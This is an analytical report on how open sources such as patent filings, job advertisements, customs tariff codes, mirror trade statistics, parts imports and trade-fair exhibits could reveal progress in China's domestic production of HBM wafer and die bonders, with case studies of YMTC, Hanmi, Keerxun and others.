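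An applicant can withdraw an application before the patent office prepares it for printing, and the text then stays private. Applicants can also reveal details early. In July 2026 Sun Yat-sen University posted the receipt for an application it had filed on 25 February. The receipt showed the title and the inventors' names 13 months before the office was due to publish the application. The invention, a laser-powered cell and a method of joining different semiconductor materials, was unrelated to HBM.

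### Finding the right documents

Patent offices sort inventions by subject under an international classification. The code H01L 21/67 covers apparatus for handling semiconductor wafers and devices during manufacture, and H01L 21/68 covers positioning them. A search under H01L 21/68 finds *Device and Method for Wafer Bonding Alignment* (2023), which describes using a reflector placed between two facing wafers to read their alignment marks.

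Similar machines can have very different patent classification codes. *Wafer bonding apparatus and method* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a bonder from YMTC, but its main code is H01L 23/00, which covers details of semiconductor devices rather than the machines that make them. *Semiconductor substrate bonding tool and methods of operation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a bonding tool from TSMC, and its main code is for soldering, with the handling codes listed after it. Someone who monitored only H01L 21/67 would miss YMTC's machine and would have to sort through etching and cleaning equipment.

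Searching by applicant avoids this problem if the monitor knows the applicant's exact name. A search for Piotech alone could miss applications in the name of its subsidiary Piotech Jianke, whose full legal name, 拓荆键科（海宁）半导体设备有限公司, appears in Piotech's filing of September 2025. New firms are harder to find this way. 上海光键半导体设备有限公司, a Shanghai company whose name also contains the character 键, dates from January 2023 and offers hybrid and laser-assisted bonders. According to the member directory of the trade association SEMI, it joined in February 2026, so a monitor who built a list of toolmakers from that directory would have added it three years after it was founded. A list of companies would also have missed Pu, whose application mentions HBM manufacturing.

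In a patent search, the choice of database matters as much as the company name. IPQwery's *Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (Group) Co., Ltd* lists 252 patents and trademarks for China's main lithography toolmaker, only 19 of them from 2021 or later. The list covers only international and American filings, so the low recent count may reflect more filing in China rather than less invention.

Inventors' names can connect firms that have no visible link. Applications must name the people who made a creative contribution to the invention, not those who only organised the work or gave support. The names therefore identify a team's technical core, and an analyst can follow them from one employer to the next. Common Chinese names make this unreliable for individuals, but it works better for groups, since the same four or five names rarely appear together by chance. Filings can also lag behind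 a job move, because an invention made within a year of leaving a job belongs to the old employer if it relates to that job, which gives the new employer a reason to wait before filing.

Patent records might have revealed Nuohe Jianwei before Naura's announcement in October 2026. Any application the startup filed when it registered in April 2025 would normally not have become public until the month of the announcement. But the startup had bought an existing bonder business along with its intellectual property. If the purchase included Chinese patents or applications, the parties had to register the transfer, and the law requires the patent office to publish a notice of it. The notice would also identify the previous owner, whom the press reports did not name.

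Monitors tend to hear about published patents sooner than about new companies, because people already look for patents. The Chinese trade site Laoyaoba, for example, publishes round-ups of new chip patents from the registry service Tianyancha.

### What a patent can reveal about the machine

The French patent consultancy KnowMade divides hybrid-bonding patents into those on bonded structures, the bonding process and equipment. Most concern structures, according to its report *YMTC's Hybrid Bonding Patents* (2025). Only the equipment patents bear directly on whether a country can build its own bonders, because a chipmaker can invent a better way of bonding wafers and use it on an imported machine.

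Hua Hong's application, by Cao and colleagues, deals with bubbles that form near the edges of bonded wafers. They fill the chamber with a gas that warms as it expands (one with a negative Joule–Thomson coefficient), whereas air would cool. Engineers usually work on a defect like this because they have seen it, so Hua Hong was probably bonding wafers, at least in trials, by January 2026. The application is no evidence that the bonder was Chinese. YMTC's patents on activating surfaces with plasma, on graphene barriers that stop copper from spreading, and on pressing wafers together during heating are good evidence that YMTC understands bonding but very weak evidence about who makes its tools.

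Alignment patents are harder to classify. One YMTC patent uses test capacitors to detect misalignment, which a chipmaker could build into its wafers whatever bonding machine it used. Another measures the wafers' positions with a laser and adjusts them during bonding, which the machine itself must do. Chen and colleagues patented a bonding apparatus that locates marks on each wafer optically. YMTC, a memory maker, was therefore designing parts of a bonder by February 2022, when it filed the American application. It may have wanted to build the machine, to have a toolmaker build it, or to keep a supplier from selling the same feature to competitors.

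Keerxun's patent application is entirely about the machine. A servo motor presses the parts together, a sensor measures the force, and a computer corrects it. The pressing head sits on a ball joint with heat-resistant disc springs, so it can tilt to match the glass panel below and absorb the shock of contact. A push rod enters the vacuum chamber through a bellows that keeps the chamber sealed as the rod moves. The application lists five inventors and has ten claims.

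A monitor can conclude from this that by 10 April 2026 Keerxun, a Chinese company, had worked out how to press parts together evenly under heat in a vacuum. HBM bonding also needs even pressure across thousands of microbumps, but the machine must place small dies one after another quickly and accurately too. The published abstract covers neither the speed nor the accuracy of placement, and Keerxun designed its machine for glass substrates. On this evidence, the company is developing a related machine, and a monitor has no reason yet to count it as an HBM bonder maker.

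Even a detailed patent application does not prove that anyone has built the machine. The law requires an invention that can be made and used and a description clear enough for a specialist to follow, but it does not require a working example. Patents on fixes for operating faults are better evidence. In Xia, when a transfer arm fails to grip a wafer firmly, the controller raises the arm in steps until the vacuum is strong enough. An engineer would probably notice this fault only on a running machine, so the Shanghai centre most likely had a working wafer bonder by October 2024, though it could have been an imported one with new control software.

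Publication delays limit what patents can add about later stages. Showing a machine in public can destroy the novelty of the inventions in it, so a toolmaker has good reason to file before an exhibition (the law allows a six-month grace period only for certain officially recognised events). If a company files one month before showing a bonder, the application will usually be published 17 months after the show. Patents can explain how an exhibited tool works, but they give no earlier warning of it. They can give much earlier warning of a company that spends years in development. Any application Piotech Jianke filed in its first year would have been public by March 2023, two and a half years before Piotech disclosed the state's investment.

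### The count of 119 patents

In May 2025 South Korean media reported that YMTC had 119 hybrid-bonding patents, Samsung 83 and SK hynix 11. TrendForce's *China's YMTC Dominates Hybrid Bonding Patents* (2025) explains that these are cumulative totals, which the news site ZDNet Korea obtained from KnowMade, though some accounts treat them as figures for 2023. YMTC's total covers publications from 2017 to January 2024, and Samsung's covers 2015 to the end of 2023. SK hynix did not start filing until 2020. KnowMade still sells the September 2024 report that contains the data, so it has an interest in making the patent race look important.

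The count was also out of date when the press reported it in May 2025. It covered applications published by January 2024, most of which had been filed by July 2022. It therefore reflected inventions that were nearly three years old and omitted more recent Chinese work.

It is unclear what counts as one patent in these totals. KnowMade's full collection has more than 5,800 published documents in about 1,600 families, or roughly 3.6 documents per family. A family is all the filings that protect one invention in different countries. A company that files at home for both a utility model and an invention patent, then files in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, can produce five documents from one bond head. Counting families avoids this duplication, but a foreign monitor still has to search Chinese records, because companies such as YMTC file many inventions only in China. YMTC has more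 than 20 families on bonding methods and filed most of them only there.

Analysts rank the patent owners differently. A KIPRO study, reported by the South Korean outlet The Elec and summarised by TrendForce, ranked Samsung second, ahead of Micron and IBM, and rated the American licensing company Adeia the most influential owner. KnowMade's *Hybrid Bonding* (2024) lists TSMC, Adeia, YMTC, Intel and Samsung as the leaders. Neither ranking separates out the firms that build bonders.

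The newcomers on KnowMade's lists may matter more to a monitor than the leaders. CXMT and the Chinese packaging firms SJSemi and TongFu have recently started to file patents. All three are likely customers for domestic bonders, and their patents suggest that they are preparing to use hybrid bonding. KnowMade's *TongFu Microelectronics is investing in hybrid bonding intellectual property* (2024) links this kind of work to China's efforts to offset American export controls. The equipment suppliers that KnowMade names as new challengers are Applied Materials, which is American, and Resonac, a Japanese materials company.

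### Samsung's licence from YMTC

Reports in February 2025 that Samsung had licensed YMTC's bonding patents gave the count more weight. TechRadar's *Well, that's unexpected*, drawing on the South Korean site ChosunBiz, says Samsung signed a contract to use YMTC's technology in flash memory with about 400 layers, probably to avoid a patent dispute. TrendForce (2025) cites a ZDNet report that Samsung would have found the patents hard to avoid in that generation and the next two. In June 2025 KnowMade still wrote that Samsung was "reportedly set to license" the patents and expected SK hynix to seek a similar deal. Neither company appears to have publicly confirmed the deal. Chinese rules require patent owners to record licences with the patent office within three months, so an entry there would be firmer evidence if the deal covers Chinese patents.

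If the reports are right, a competitor with a large research budget chose to pay YMTC rather than design around its patents or fight them in court. That choice is stronger evidence of the patents' quality than any count of them. YMTC itself began with a licence from Xperi, now Adeia, and has mass-produced flash memory by this method for about four years.

But the licence covers bonding one whole wafer of flash memory to another, and HBM makers need machines that place single dies. The reports describe rights to a method and mention no sale of equipment, so Samsung would have to get its bonders elsewhere. The licence is not a sign of toolmaking, because a country could own valuable bonding patents and still import every bonder.

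### Padded counts and missing patents

Public money encourages Chinese companies to collect patents. In June 2024 Shanghai's Pudong district named 207 organisations that would receive support for putting "high-value" patents into production (上海市浦东新区知识产权局, *关于公布2024年度浦东新区科技发展基金知识产权专项*, 2024). One of the first entries is for a method of making plastic boxes. When a patent can help win a subsidy, companies have a reason to file for small changes they would otherwise ignore. National regulations now forbid fraud and require applications to rest on genuine inventive work, and the patent office can reject an application on these grounds at the preliminary check. This rule can remove fake inventions, but trivial ones can still pass.

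Pudong's subsidy list names each organisation and gives the title and number of its patent. A bonder patent on such a list would also show that local officials had accepted a claim that the company was putting it into production.

Analysts can also check which applications and patents a company keeps paying for. An application lapses if the company does not request a full examination within three years, and a granted patent lapses if the company stops paying the annual fees. A company that pays for both, and for protection abroad, probably values the invention itself. These payments are a good guide to a portfolio's quality, but they take years to observe, so they are of little use for early warning.

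Missing patents are harder to correct for. To get a patent, a company has to describe its invention clearly enough for a competitor's engineers to reproduce it. Much of what makes a bonder work is its force settings, heating profiles and calibration routines, which a competitor could use inside its own factory without anyone noticing, so secrecy may protect them better than a patent would. Toolmakers do patent features that a competitor could see in a machine on sale. A company that sells only to one domestic customer has less to fear from copying, so it has less reason to file.

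A cluster of equipment patents from one team is fairly strong evidence of a development program, while the absence of patents is weak evidence against one. National patent totals are of little use as evidence either way.

### What employers reveal when they hire

Job advertisements can show which skills a company needs, and those needs change as a program advances. A firm needs specialists in motion control, optics and heat to design a bonder, then assembly technicians and parts buyers as it prepares to build machines in quantity. Once machines reach customers, it needs field engineers nearby to install and repair them. If a Chinese bonder maker advertised for service staff in Hefei, where CXMT has its headquarters, that would hint that it had a machine on trial there. These inferences are based on how toolmakers work in general, and no published study appears to have tracked China's bonder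 makers this way.

Researchers have used job postings to study China's artificial intelligence workforce. *China's AI Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes 6.8 million Chinese job postings that CSET collected with the data company AMPLYFI. About 10 percent of the technical jobs were certainly AI jobs, because the postings used terms such as "machine learning". *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023) mapped AI postings by city and looked separately at employers in defence and surveillance. Of its 58,228 postings, 78 percent were in three regions around Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta and Beijing, according to CSET's *Summary of Assessing China's AI Workforce*.

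The CSET studies found where an industry was recruiting, which is easier than finding a single project. Most of the postings sought people with no more than about five years' experience, and CSET notes that experienced workers may find jobs through personal contacts. This is a serious gap for detecting a bonder program, because the most revealing hire would be a senior engineer from an established foreign toolmaker, who may be recruited without an advertisement.

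The studies were also slow. A report by Peterson and colleagues dated November 2023 used postings from spring 2021, about two and a half years earlier. The delay came from the analysis, since postings are public the day they go up. A monitor who wanted early warning would have to collect advertisements continuously, because employers take them down once they fill the jobs.

*The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, combined job postings with procurement documents, company filings and its own tests of language models to show how Chinese authorities use AI for censorship and surveillance. Combining sources is probably a better way to monitor toolmakers too, because an advertisement for a bonding engineer is weak evidence by itself. If the same company has also filed equipment patents and raised money for a bonder, the advertisement can help date the program.

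Searching job advertisements for 键合 ("bonding") would also bring up many jobs at ordinary packaging plants, because the term appears in the Chinese name for wire bonding, the much older technique of connecting a chip to its package with fine wires. Other results may be for field engineers at foreign bonder makers' service offices in China, or for engineers to run imported machines at a Chinese memory maker. Knowing the employer settles most of these cases, but recruitment agencies often describe the client only as a leading equipment company. Some employers also advertise jobs they do not intend to fill soon.

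Chinese companies commonly visit campuses in autumn to hire students who will graduate the following summer, so campus recruitment may reveal a plan to expand about nine months before the new staff start work. CSET found that many junior postings asked for fresh graduates. However, campus notices usually describe broad fields such as mechanical or optical engineering, and a large toolmaker could assign the recruits to any product.

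Headcounts in company accounts are more dependable but are published later. Listed Chinese companies report research staff numbers in their annual reports, which are due within four months of the end of the year, so an engineer who joins in January may not appear in the figures until 16 months later. The total usually covers the whole group, so a bonder team at Naura would be a small part of it.

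Unlisted companies publish no such figure, but their costs can give a rough limit. Nuohe Jianwei lost 29.9 million yuan in 2025 and had little revenue. If an engineer costs 500,000 yuan a year, an assumed figure, the whole loss would pay for

29.9 million ÷ 0.5 million ≈ 60 engineers,

and the true number was probably lower because the company also had to pay for parts and premises. A team of that size could recruit everyone it needed with a few dozen advertisements, or with none if it took over an existing group, as Nuohe Jianwei did.

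A government that wants secrecy can also keep the employer anonymous and hide the staff. Organisers of a lithography project in Shenzhen reportedly gave some engineers false identities. The bonder makers known so far are commercial firms that need customers and recruits, so most have little reason to take such measures.

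## Imports of bonding tools and of the parts inside them

A company can develop a bonder without selling shares, filing patents or advertising jobs, but it will probably need some foreign parts. Goods that enter China legally need a customs declaration whoever the buyer is, and the government publishes totals from those declarations within weeks. Trade figures are therefore among the quickest signs of a toolmaking program, but they cover so many other goods that a bonder is hard to find in them.

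### From a declaration to a published figure

An importer declares each shipment under a numerical code. The first six digits are the same worldwide, and each country can add its own. China uses ten. HSCIQ's *制造半导体器件或集成电路用的 I 线光刻机* breaks down the code for an I-line lithography machine, an older type that prints circuit patterns with ultraviolet light. The first four digits, 8486, cover machines that make chips and flat-panel displays. The first six, 848620, cover those that make chips, and the first eight, 84862039, cover a group of pattern-printing machines. The last two identify the I-line type. Importers also declare the number of machines and their weight, so a monitor can calculate an average price per machine.

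China's equipment import figures come out monthly. Reportify's *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025), a copy of a Bank of America research note, covered September 2025 on 27 October, and the bank's next note covered October on 24 November. A bonder that arrived on 1 October would have been in the figures about eight weeks later, whereas a patent application is usually published after 18 months.

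Chinese customs also sorts imports by place. CEIC's *China USD*, a commercial copy of the official data, has a series by the importer's province. Another CEIC series sorts imports by where buyers use the goods, down to individual cities. If a Shanghai trading company imported a bonder for a factory in Hefei, the first series would presumably list the import under Shanghai and the second under Anhui, Hefei's province.

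City import figures could be useful for spotting bonder purchases because the machines are expensive. In June 2026 SK hynix ordered thermocompression bonders from Hanmi for 44.2 billion won ($28.7 million). The Korea Herald's *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4* cites industry watchers' estimate of about 15 machines, or roughly $1.9 million each. Anhui province imported $3.5 billion of goods in February 2026, so an order of that size would be less than 1 percent of its monthly total. In Anqing, a smaller city in the province, median monthly imports were $32 million between 2012 and March 2025, so the same order would nearly double a typical month's total.

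Every legal import into China is also an export from another country, which keeps its own record. Statisticians call these paired records mirror statistics. China could stop publishing a revealing series, but it could not withdraw the matching South Korean or Japanese figures. Exporting countries publish their figures about as quickly as China does. Japan released its trade statistics for June 2026 on 22 July, according to Japan Customs' *What's New*.

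Import and export records of the same trade rarely match exactly, because import values usually include freight and insurance, export values usually don't, and a machine that leaves in December may arrive in January. Analysts can also get different answers from the same country's data. A Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data, republished in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, puts direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States at about $2 billion in 2025. Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* gives the American share as 9 percent of $51.1 billion, or about $4.6 billion. The analysts may have chosen different customs codes, or one may have counted by where a machine was made and the other by where it was shipped from.

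### Which codes cover a bonder

Subheading 8486.40 covers machines that assemble semiconductor devices. The UN Statistics Division's *Classification Detail* also lists under it machines that make or repair masks (the templates for circuit patterns) and machines that lift and move chips, wafers and displays. Finer national codes help only a little to separate these machines. The table combines the Chinese lines from HTSHub, the South Korean lines from Treayo's *本章注释十一(c)所列机器及装置* and the Japanese line from the Japan Tariff Association's *HS Code 8486.40*.

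| Country | Code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 84864021 | Machines that encapsulate chips in plastic |
| China | 84864022 | Wire bonders |
| China | 84864029 | All other assembly and packaging machines |
| China | 84869020 | Parts of wire bonders |
| South Korea | 8486402010 | Die-attach machines, tape bonders and wire bonders |
| South Korea | 8486402080 | Machines for bonding dies and for washing wafers, carriers or tubes |
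| Japan | 8486.40-000 | Everything in the subheading |

A thermocompression bonder imported into China belongs, by elimination, under tariff code 84864029, along with any other assembly machine that neither encapsulates chips nor bonds wires. When the same bonder is exported from South Korea, it could plausibly fall under either of two codes, and a monitor would have to ask the exporter or the customs service which one it uses.

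Hybrid bonders are harder to classify. In an American customs ruling, reproduced in TariffLens' *The tariff classification of an automatic dicing saw from Japan*, the customs service rejected an importer's argument that a saw for cutting wafers into dies was packaging equipment. It treated cutting as the last step of manufacture (8486.20) and die bonding as part of assembly (8486.40). By that reasoning, a machine that joins whole wafers before they are cut might count as manufacturing equipment, and one that places single dies would count as assembly equipment. But another ruling, TariffLens' *N342524*, cites an American statistical note that lists dicing as assembly. Chinese officials do not have to follow either ruling, so a search for hybrid bonders should include both subheadings.

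For HBM, 84864029 will probably remain the tariff line to monitor for some years. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in March that JEDEC was considering another increase in the permitted height of HBM packages, to about 900 micrometres, which could delay the use of hybrid bonding in mass production by five years.

The average price roughly indicates what kind of machines were imported. Suppose, as an invented example, that China records 40 machines from South Korea under this code in one month, worth $10 million in total. The average is $250,000. An HBM bonder costs $1.9 million, so no more than five of the 40 can be HBM bonders, and most must be cheaper machines.

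A separate code for thermocompression bonders would remove much of this guesswork. *关于执行 2026 年关税调整方案及有关事宜的公告* (2025), from China's General Administration of Customs, explains that customs creates ten-digit codes when a tax concession applies to only part of a tariff line. Treayo's *What is the China import tariff for HS 84864029?* shows zero duty for the tariff line for assembly equipment and a full code ending in 00, which suggests that customs has not subdivided it. I-line lithography machines are also duty-free yet have their own code, so officials must sometimes have other reasons for creating one. The government issues a new tariff each year, most recently in the State Council Tariff Commission's *国务院关税税则委员会关于发布《中华人民共和国进出口税则（2026）》的公告* (2025), so a monitor should check for a bonder code every January.

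### Parts that travel under other headings

Parts made specifically for chipmaking machines go under 8486.90. But under the tariff's general rules, a component that has its own heading in the chapters on machinery and electrical goods is classified there, even if the buyer plans to put it in a bonder. Optical and measuring instruments have a separate chapter. Many of the components that determine a bonder's accuracy therefore enter the country under headings unrelated to chips. The headings below are the usual ones, though a customs officer may classify a particular item differently.

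| Part | Job in a bonder | Usual heading | Other goods under the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or servo motor | Moves the stage and the bond head | 8501 | Motors for factories, vehicles and appliances |
| Optical encoder | Measures the stage's position | 9031 | Measuring and inspection equipment for many industries |
| Heating element | Heats the die | 8516 | Water heaters, ovens and hair dryers |
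| Camera | Finds the alignment marks | 8525 | Security, television and consumer cameras |

A complete motion stage (the moving platform that positions a wafer or die) may count as a part under 8486.90 if it is built to fit only chipmaking machines, but a general-purpose stage will not. Keerxun's press, described in the previous section, uses a servo motor, a force sensor and a computer, and an importer could declare each under a different heading.

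Published customs figures leave out company names, so export records that name the buyer would be much more useful. Encoder and stage makers know which Chinese companies order from them and in what quantities, just as Hanmi knows who buys its bonders. A monitor with access to those order books could see a toolmaker go from buying two encoders to buying two hundred.

### Rising parts with flat tool imports

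A domestic program should leave two patterns in the trade figures. In the first, imports of parts rise while imports of finished tools stay level, because the country is assembling some of its own machines. The number of domestic machines built in a year is roughly

*D* = (*P* − *s* × *B*) ÷ *c*,

where *P* is spending on imported bonder parts, *B* is the number of imported bonders already in use, *s* is the spare parts each of those needs in a year, and *c* is the value of foreign parts in each domestic machine.

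In an example with invented numbers, a country has 200 imported bonders that each need $50,000 of spares a year, and each bonder it builds contains $400,000 of foreign parts. If it imports $30 million of bonder parts in a year, $10 million covers spares and the remaining $20 million is enough for the foreign parts in 50 domestic machines.

That $20 million would be too small to notice in the national figures. It is 0.04 percent of the $51.1 billion that China spent on imported chipmaking equipment in 2025. Those imports fell by $2.5 billion in a single month, from $7.1 billion in September to $4.6 billion in October, which is 125 times the hypothetical program's annual parts bill.

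Actual exports from the customs district around the ports of Moji and Shimonoseki in western Japan show the same difficulty in a narrower case (Japan Customs, 2025). In 2024, exports to China under 8486.40, the subheading that includes bonders, were 12.3 billion yen, 2.2 times the 2023 figure. Exports of parts under 8486.90 were 6.8 billion yen, 22.8 percent of the 2023 figure. The 2023 totals were therefore about 5.6 billion yen for machines and 30 billion yen for parts.

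Both codes cover much more than bonders, so the apparent shift in China from building tools to buying them may not be real. The district's exports of display-making machines to China also doubled, to 59.8 billion yen, so the extra machines may well have been handling equipment for display factories. The fall in parts, about 23 billion yen, was more than seven times the invented program's $20 million (at 150 yen to the dollar). The figures also cover only one district, and exporters may have switched ports.

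### Falling tool imports with growing HBM output

The second pattern comes later, when domestic machines have begun to replace foreign ones. The country then buys fewer bonders abroad but produces more HBM than its imported machines seem able to stack. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| Year | Bonders imported | Imported bonders in use | Good stacks made | Good stacks per imported bonder |
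|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 6.0 million | 60,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 140 | 8.4 million | 60,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 150 | 12.0 million | 80,000 |

At 60,000 stacks each, the 150 imported bonders could have made 9 million stacks in the third year. The other 3 million would need 50 more machines, which might be domestic. But the imported bonders could have made all 12 million without any domestic machines if the share of good stacks had risen from 45 to 60 percent. If CXMT raised its reported HBM3E yields to SK hynix's level, it could more than double its output of good stacks without adding a bonder. The monitor therefore needs a separate estimate of yield, as well as a figure for HBM output, which CXMT does not publish.

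A fall in imports may also come late or not at all. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment* reports that Naura, AMEC, ACM Research and Piotech all had record revenues in 2025. Equipment imports also reached a record that year, up 4 percent from 2024, according to Silverado. Chinese chipmakers were buying more domestic and foreign tools because they were building more factories. If HBM makers expand as quickly, domestic bonders could take a large share of new orders while imports stay flat.

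### The record of Hanmi's sales to China

Hanmi earned 71.2 percent of global revenue from HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, selling $247.7 million of the machines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025). Another South Korean company, SEMES, came second with 13.1 percent. Together they made more than four-fifths of all sales by value, so South Korea's export record is the most useful one to check. It leaves out machines sold to factories in South Korea, but those aren't needed for monitoring China.

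Hanmi supplied thermocompression bonders to Chinese customers in 2024, according to industry sources quoted in TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025). In April 2025, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) cited a report by the South Korean outlet Money Today that Chinese orders were rising as memory makers there expanded production of HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. The report gave no number for China. Nearly 90 percent of Hanmi's first-quarter sales came from abroad, but the American memory maker Micron was a major buyer and had reportedly ordered around 50 bonders, so a jump in Hanmi's exports is not by itself evidence of Chinese purchases.

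On 13 May 2025, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* repeated a claim by EE Times China that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping TC bonders. TrendForce presented the claim as a rumour, and Hanmi does not appear to have confirmed it publicly. EE Times China expected that a halt would sharply slow the growth of China's HBM capacity. It named only one Chinese alternative, PrecisioNext's Loong series, which it described as unproven in mass production and limited to processes such as the one that places a film between dies.

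If the rumour was true, a supply cut would have reduced imports before the domestic replacement was ready, and the trade figures would have looked like the start of successful substitution. A monitor could distinguish a supply cut from substitution only by checking whether HBM output continued to grow, and even then stockpiled machines could sustain output for a while.

Ten months later, before exhibiting at the SEMICON China trade fair in Shanghai in March 2026, Hanmi announced that foundries in China and Taiwan had recently requested its new 2.5D bonders, which mount processors and HBM in one package, and that it was about to supply them, according to ZDNet Korea. Hanmi did not claim new Chinese orders for machines that stack memory. The announcement is evidence that Hanmi had not banned all bonder sales to China in 2026, but it does not show whether the company had stopped selling the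 machines that stack HBM.

조 reported that by September Hanmi was supplying most of its new 2.5D range to foundries and packaging companies for volume production. 이 reported the Taiwanese sale, but neither article identified a Chinese buyer. 권's October article, *한미반도체, 삼성전기서 245억 장비 수주…첫 대형 발주* (2026), lists SK hynix and Micron among the customers for Hanmi's HBM bonders, but no Chinese company. Any sales to Chinese companies may have been kept private, or there may have been none.

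South Korean customs data could settle part of the question. If exports to China under both possible bonder codes fell almost to zero after May 2025, a halt would look likely. Continued exports would be harder to interpret because the same codes also cover cheaper machines. From spring 2026, the exports might also include the 2.5D bonders, which the codes do not distinguish from machines for HBM.

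Neither the widely quoted total for South Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China nor its growth rate shows how much was spent on bonders. Nikkei Asia, as relayed by TrendForce, reported that these exports rose 42.4 percent to $1.4 billion in 2024. An industry expert estimated that about half went to Chinese memory firms and the rest to factories that Samsung and SK hynix run in Xi'an and Wuxi. If the Chinese firms had spent their entire half, about $700 million, on HBM bonders, they would have bought about 370 machines. TechInsights' figures imply that all suppliers together sold about $348 million of HBM bonders worldwide in the first nine months of 2025, or some 180 machines at the same price. Most of the $700 million must therefore have been spent on other equipment.

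Provincial figures have the same weakness. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found in March that equipment imports were growing more slowly and concentrating in major chipmaking locations such as Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. TechInsights attributes this to the expansion of domestic production and advanced processes. These places have many kinds of factories, so the concentration is weak evidence about HBM. A monitor could learn more from monthly imports of assembly equipment alone, in the cities where memory makers are building packaging plants.

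### Stockpiles, detours and spare parts

A buyer who expects new export controls will order early. Imports then jump and later fall, while HBM output keeps growing as technicians install the stored machines. To test for stockpiling, a monitor can compare the date of the jump with news about controls and estimate how many machines are still uninstalled. The rise in Chinese orders that Money Today reported in April 2025 came just before the rumoured halt, so stockpiling is a reasonable explanation.

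Import figures by country are misleading because toolmakers also ship equipment to China from outside their home countries. In 2025 China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, both records, according to KrASIA. Three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, had nearly $19 billion in revenue from China in their 2025 financial years, according to index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. That revenue probably includes services and other goods not counted in the equipment figures, but it is so far above the $2 billion of equipment imported directly from the United States that much of the companies' equipment must have reached China from other countries.

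Shipping through a third country can be legal, and a monitor looking only at direct trade with South Korea or the United States would miss it. Bonder shipments to Singapore are hard to interpret because Micron began building an HBM packaging line there in January 2025. South Korean bonders sent to Singapore could be for Micron, or a dealer could send them on to China. Comparing South Korean exports to Singapore with Chinese imports of Korean-made machines might reveal bonders that reached China this way, if the importer declared their origin honestly.

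Tariff codes usually do not distinguish new machines from used ones. A used bonder may have a low declared value, so the price filter would wrongly exclude it. A company may also buy an old machine to take apart, as engineers on China's lithography prototype reportedly did to get components. The customs record would show an ordinary tool import.

Very small shipments can also matter, because a dozen parts could give a competitor something to copy while making almost no difference to the trade figures. South Korean prosecutors indicted a former SEMES employee for allegedly supplying 12 spin chucks, key parts of the company's wafer-cleaning machines, to a parts maker founded by another former SEMES researcher. TrendForce reported the case in an article on Chinese demand for South Korean tools.

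Most imported parts are for machines other than Chinese-made bonders. China's existing foreign tools need spares, and domestic makers of etching and deposition machines also buy motors, sensors and cameras. Tax concessions might help to separate these uses. Under a notice from China's finance ministry and four other government bodies (2019), companies that make listed types of major equipment can import listed parts without paying duty or import VAT. A 2021 notice revised the lists. If a bonder and its parts appeared on them, a monitor would have an official record of which parts domestic bonder makers still needed from abroad.

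The 2019 notice also lists equipment that no longer qualifies for tax-free import, presumably because officials think Chinese versions are good enough. Adding thermocompression bonders to that list would be a clear sign that officials trust the Chinese machines, although they might also do so to protect a domestic maker whose machines were still inferior.

### When toolmakers stop importing parts

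Even if a monitor could isolate bonder parts perfectly, imports of those parts would stop being a reliable sign of production as Chinese suppliers improved. In the earlier invented example, the country spent $10 million on spares and $20 million on parts for 50 domestic bonders. If local suppliers then replaced most of the components, the foreign content of each bonder might fall from $400,000 to $100,000. The country could then build 100 bonders with $10 million of imported parts. With spending on spares unchanged, its total imports would drop from $30 million to $20 million while production doubled. A monitor using the old value of *c* would estimate 25 new machines instead of 100.

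A Chinese company that makes modules for loading wafers into chipmaking machines claims to produce up to 90 percent of the modules' key components itself, according to a prospectus on HKEXnews (2026). That figure is a maximum from a company trying to attract investors, and loading wafers requires less precision than bonding. But Chinese toolmakers could buy these modules domestically instead of importing them.

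Hanmi has gone through the same change. From 1998 it used saws from the Japanese company Disco in its machines for cutting and sorting chip packages. In 2021 it introduced its own saw, which it had developed to reduce its dependence on Japan. According to 권, by early October 2026 Hanmi had sold more than 200 of the combined machines that year, over twice as many as the year before. Japanese exports of saws to Hanmi would have been a reasonable guide to its production before 2021, but afterwards they could have fallen to zero while its sales doubled.

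## Trade fairs and product announcements

Even a toolmaker that no longer depends on foreign parts needs customers, and many of them attend trade fairs. SEMICON China, held in Shanghai in March 2026, covered more than 100,000 square metres, according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026). Visitors can note a machine's name, question the staff and pick up a data sheet, so exhibits are among the easiest signs to collect. But companies choose when to show a machine, so the date of an exhibit can be a poor guide to how far a program has progressed.

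### Why toolmakers exhibit

Foreign suppliers go to Shanghai to meet the memory makers it attracts. The Japanese company Fasford chose SEMICON China 2026 to unveil XERDIA for the first time, a die bonder it developed partly for larger memory devices, according to AEI's *Fasford to Unveil New Die Bonder at SEMICON China* (2026). A representative of a German firm told City News Service that his company was developing an "only-for-China" system to protect its position in China.

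Chinese toolmakers also exhibit to attract investors. Piotech's share price more than doubled in 2025, and financial news outlets may cover a new machine before anyone has bought it. Most details of the 2026 fair that reached English readers came from STAR Market Daily, a financial newspaper. Officials are another likely audience, since they hand out subsidies and reportedly require chipmakers to buy domestic tools. Companies therefore have an incentive to announce machines early and describe them favorably.

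A company may also avoid trade fairs because an exhibit would show competitors and foreign governments what it can do, or because it already has a committed customer and may gain little from showing its machine to anyone else.

### Reading a bonder data sheet

The data sheet for the XBC300 Gen2 D2W, a hybrid bonder from the German company SUSS, is typical. *Permanent bonding solutions* describes a machine that places single dies on 200 or 300 millimetre wafers with an accuracy of ±100 nanometres and also prepares the surfaces for bonding.

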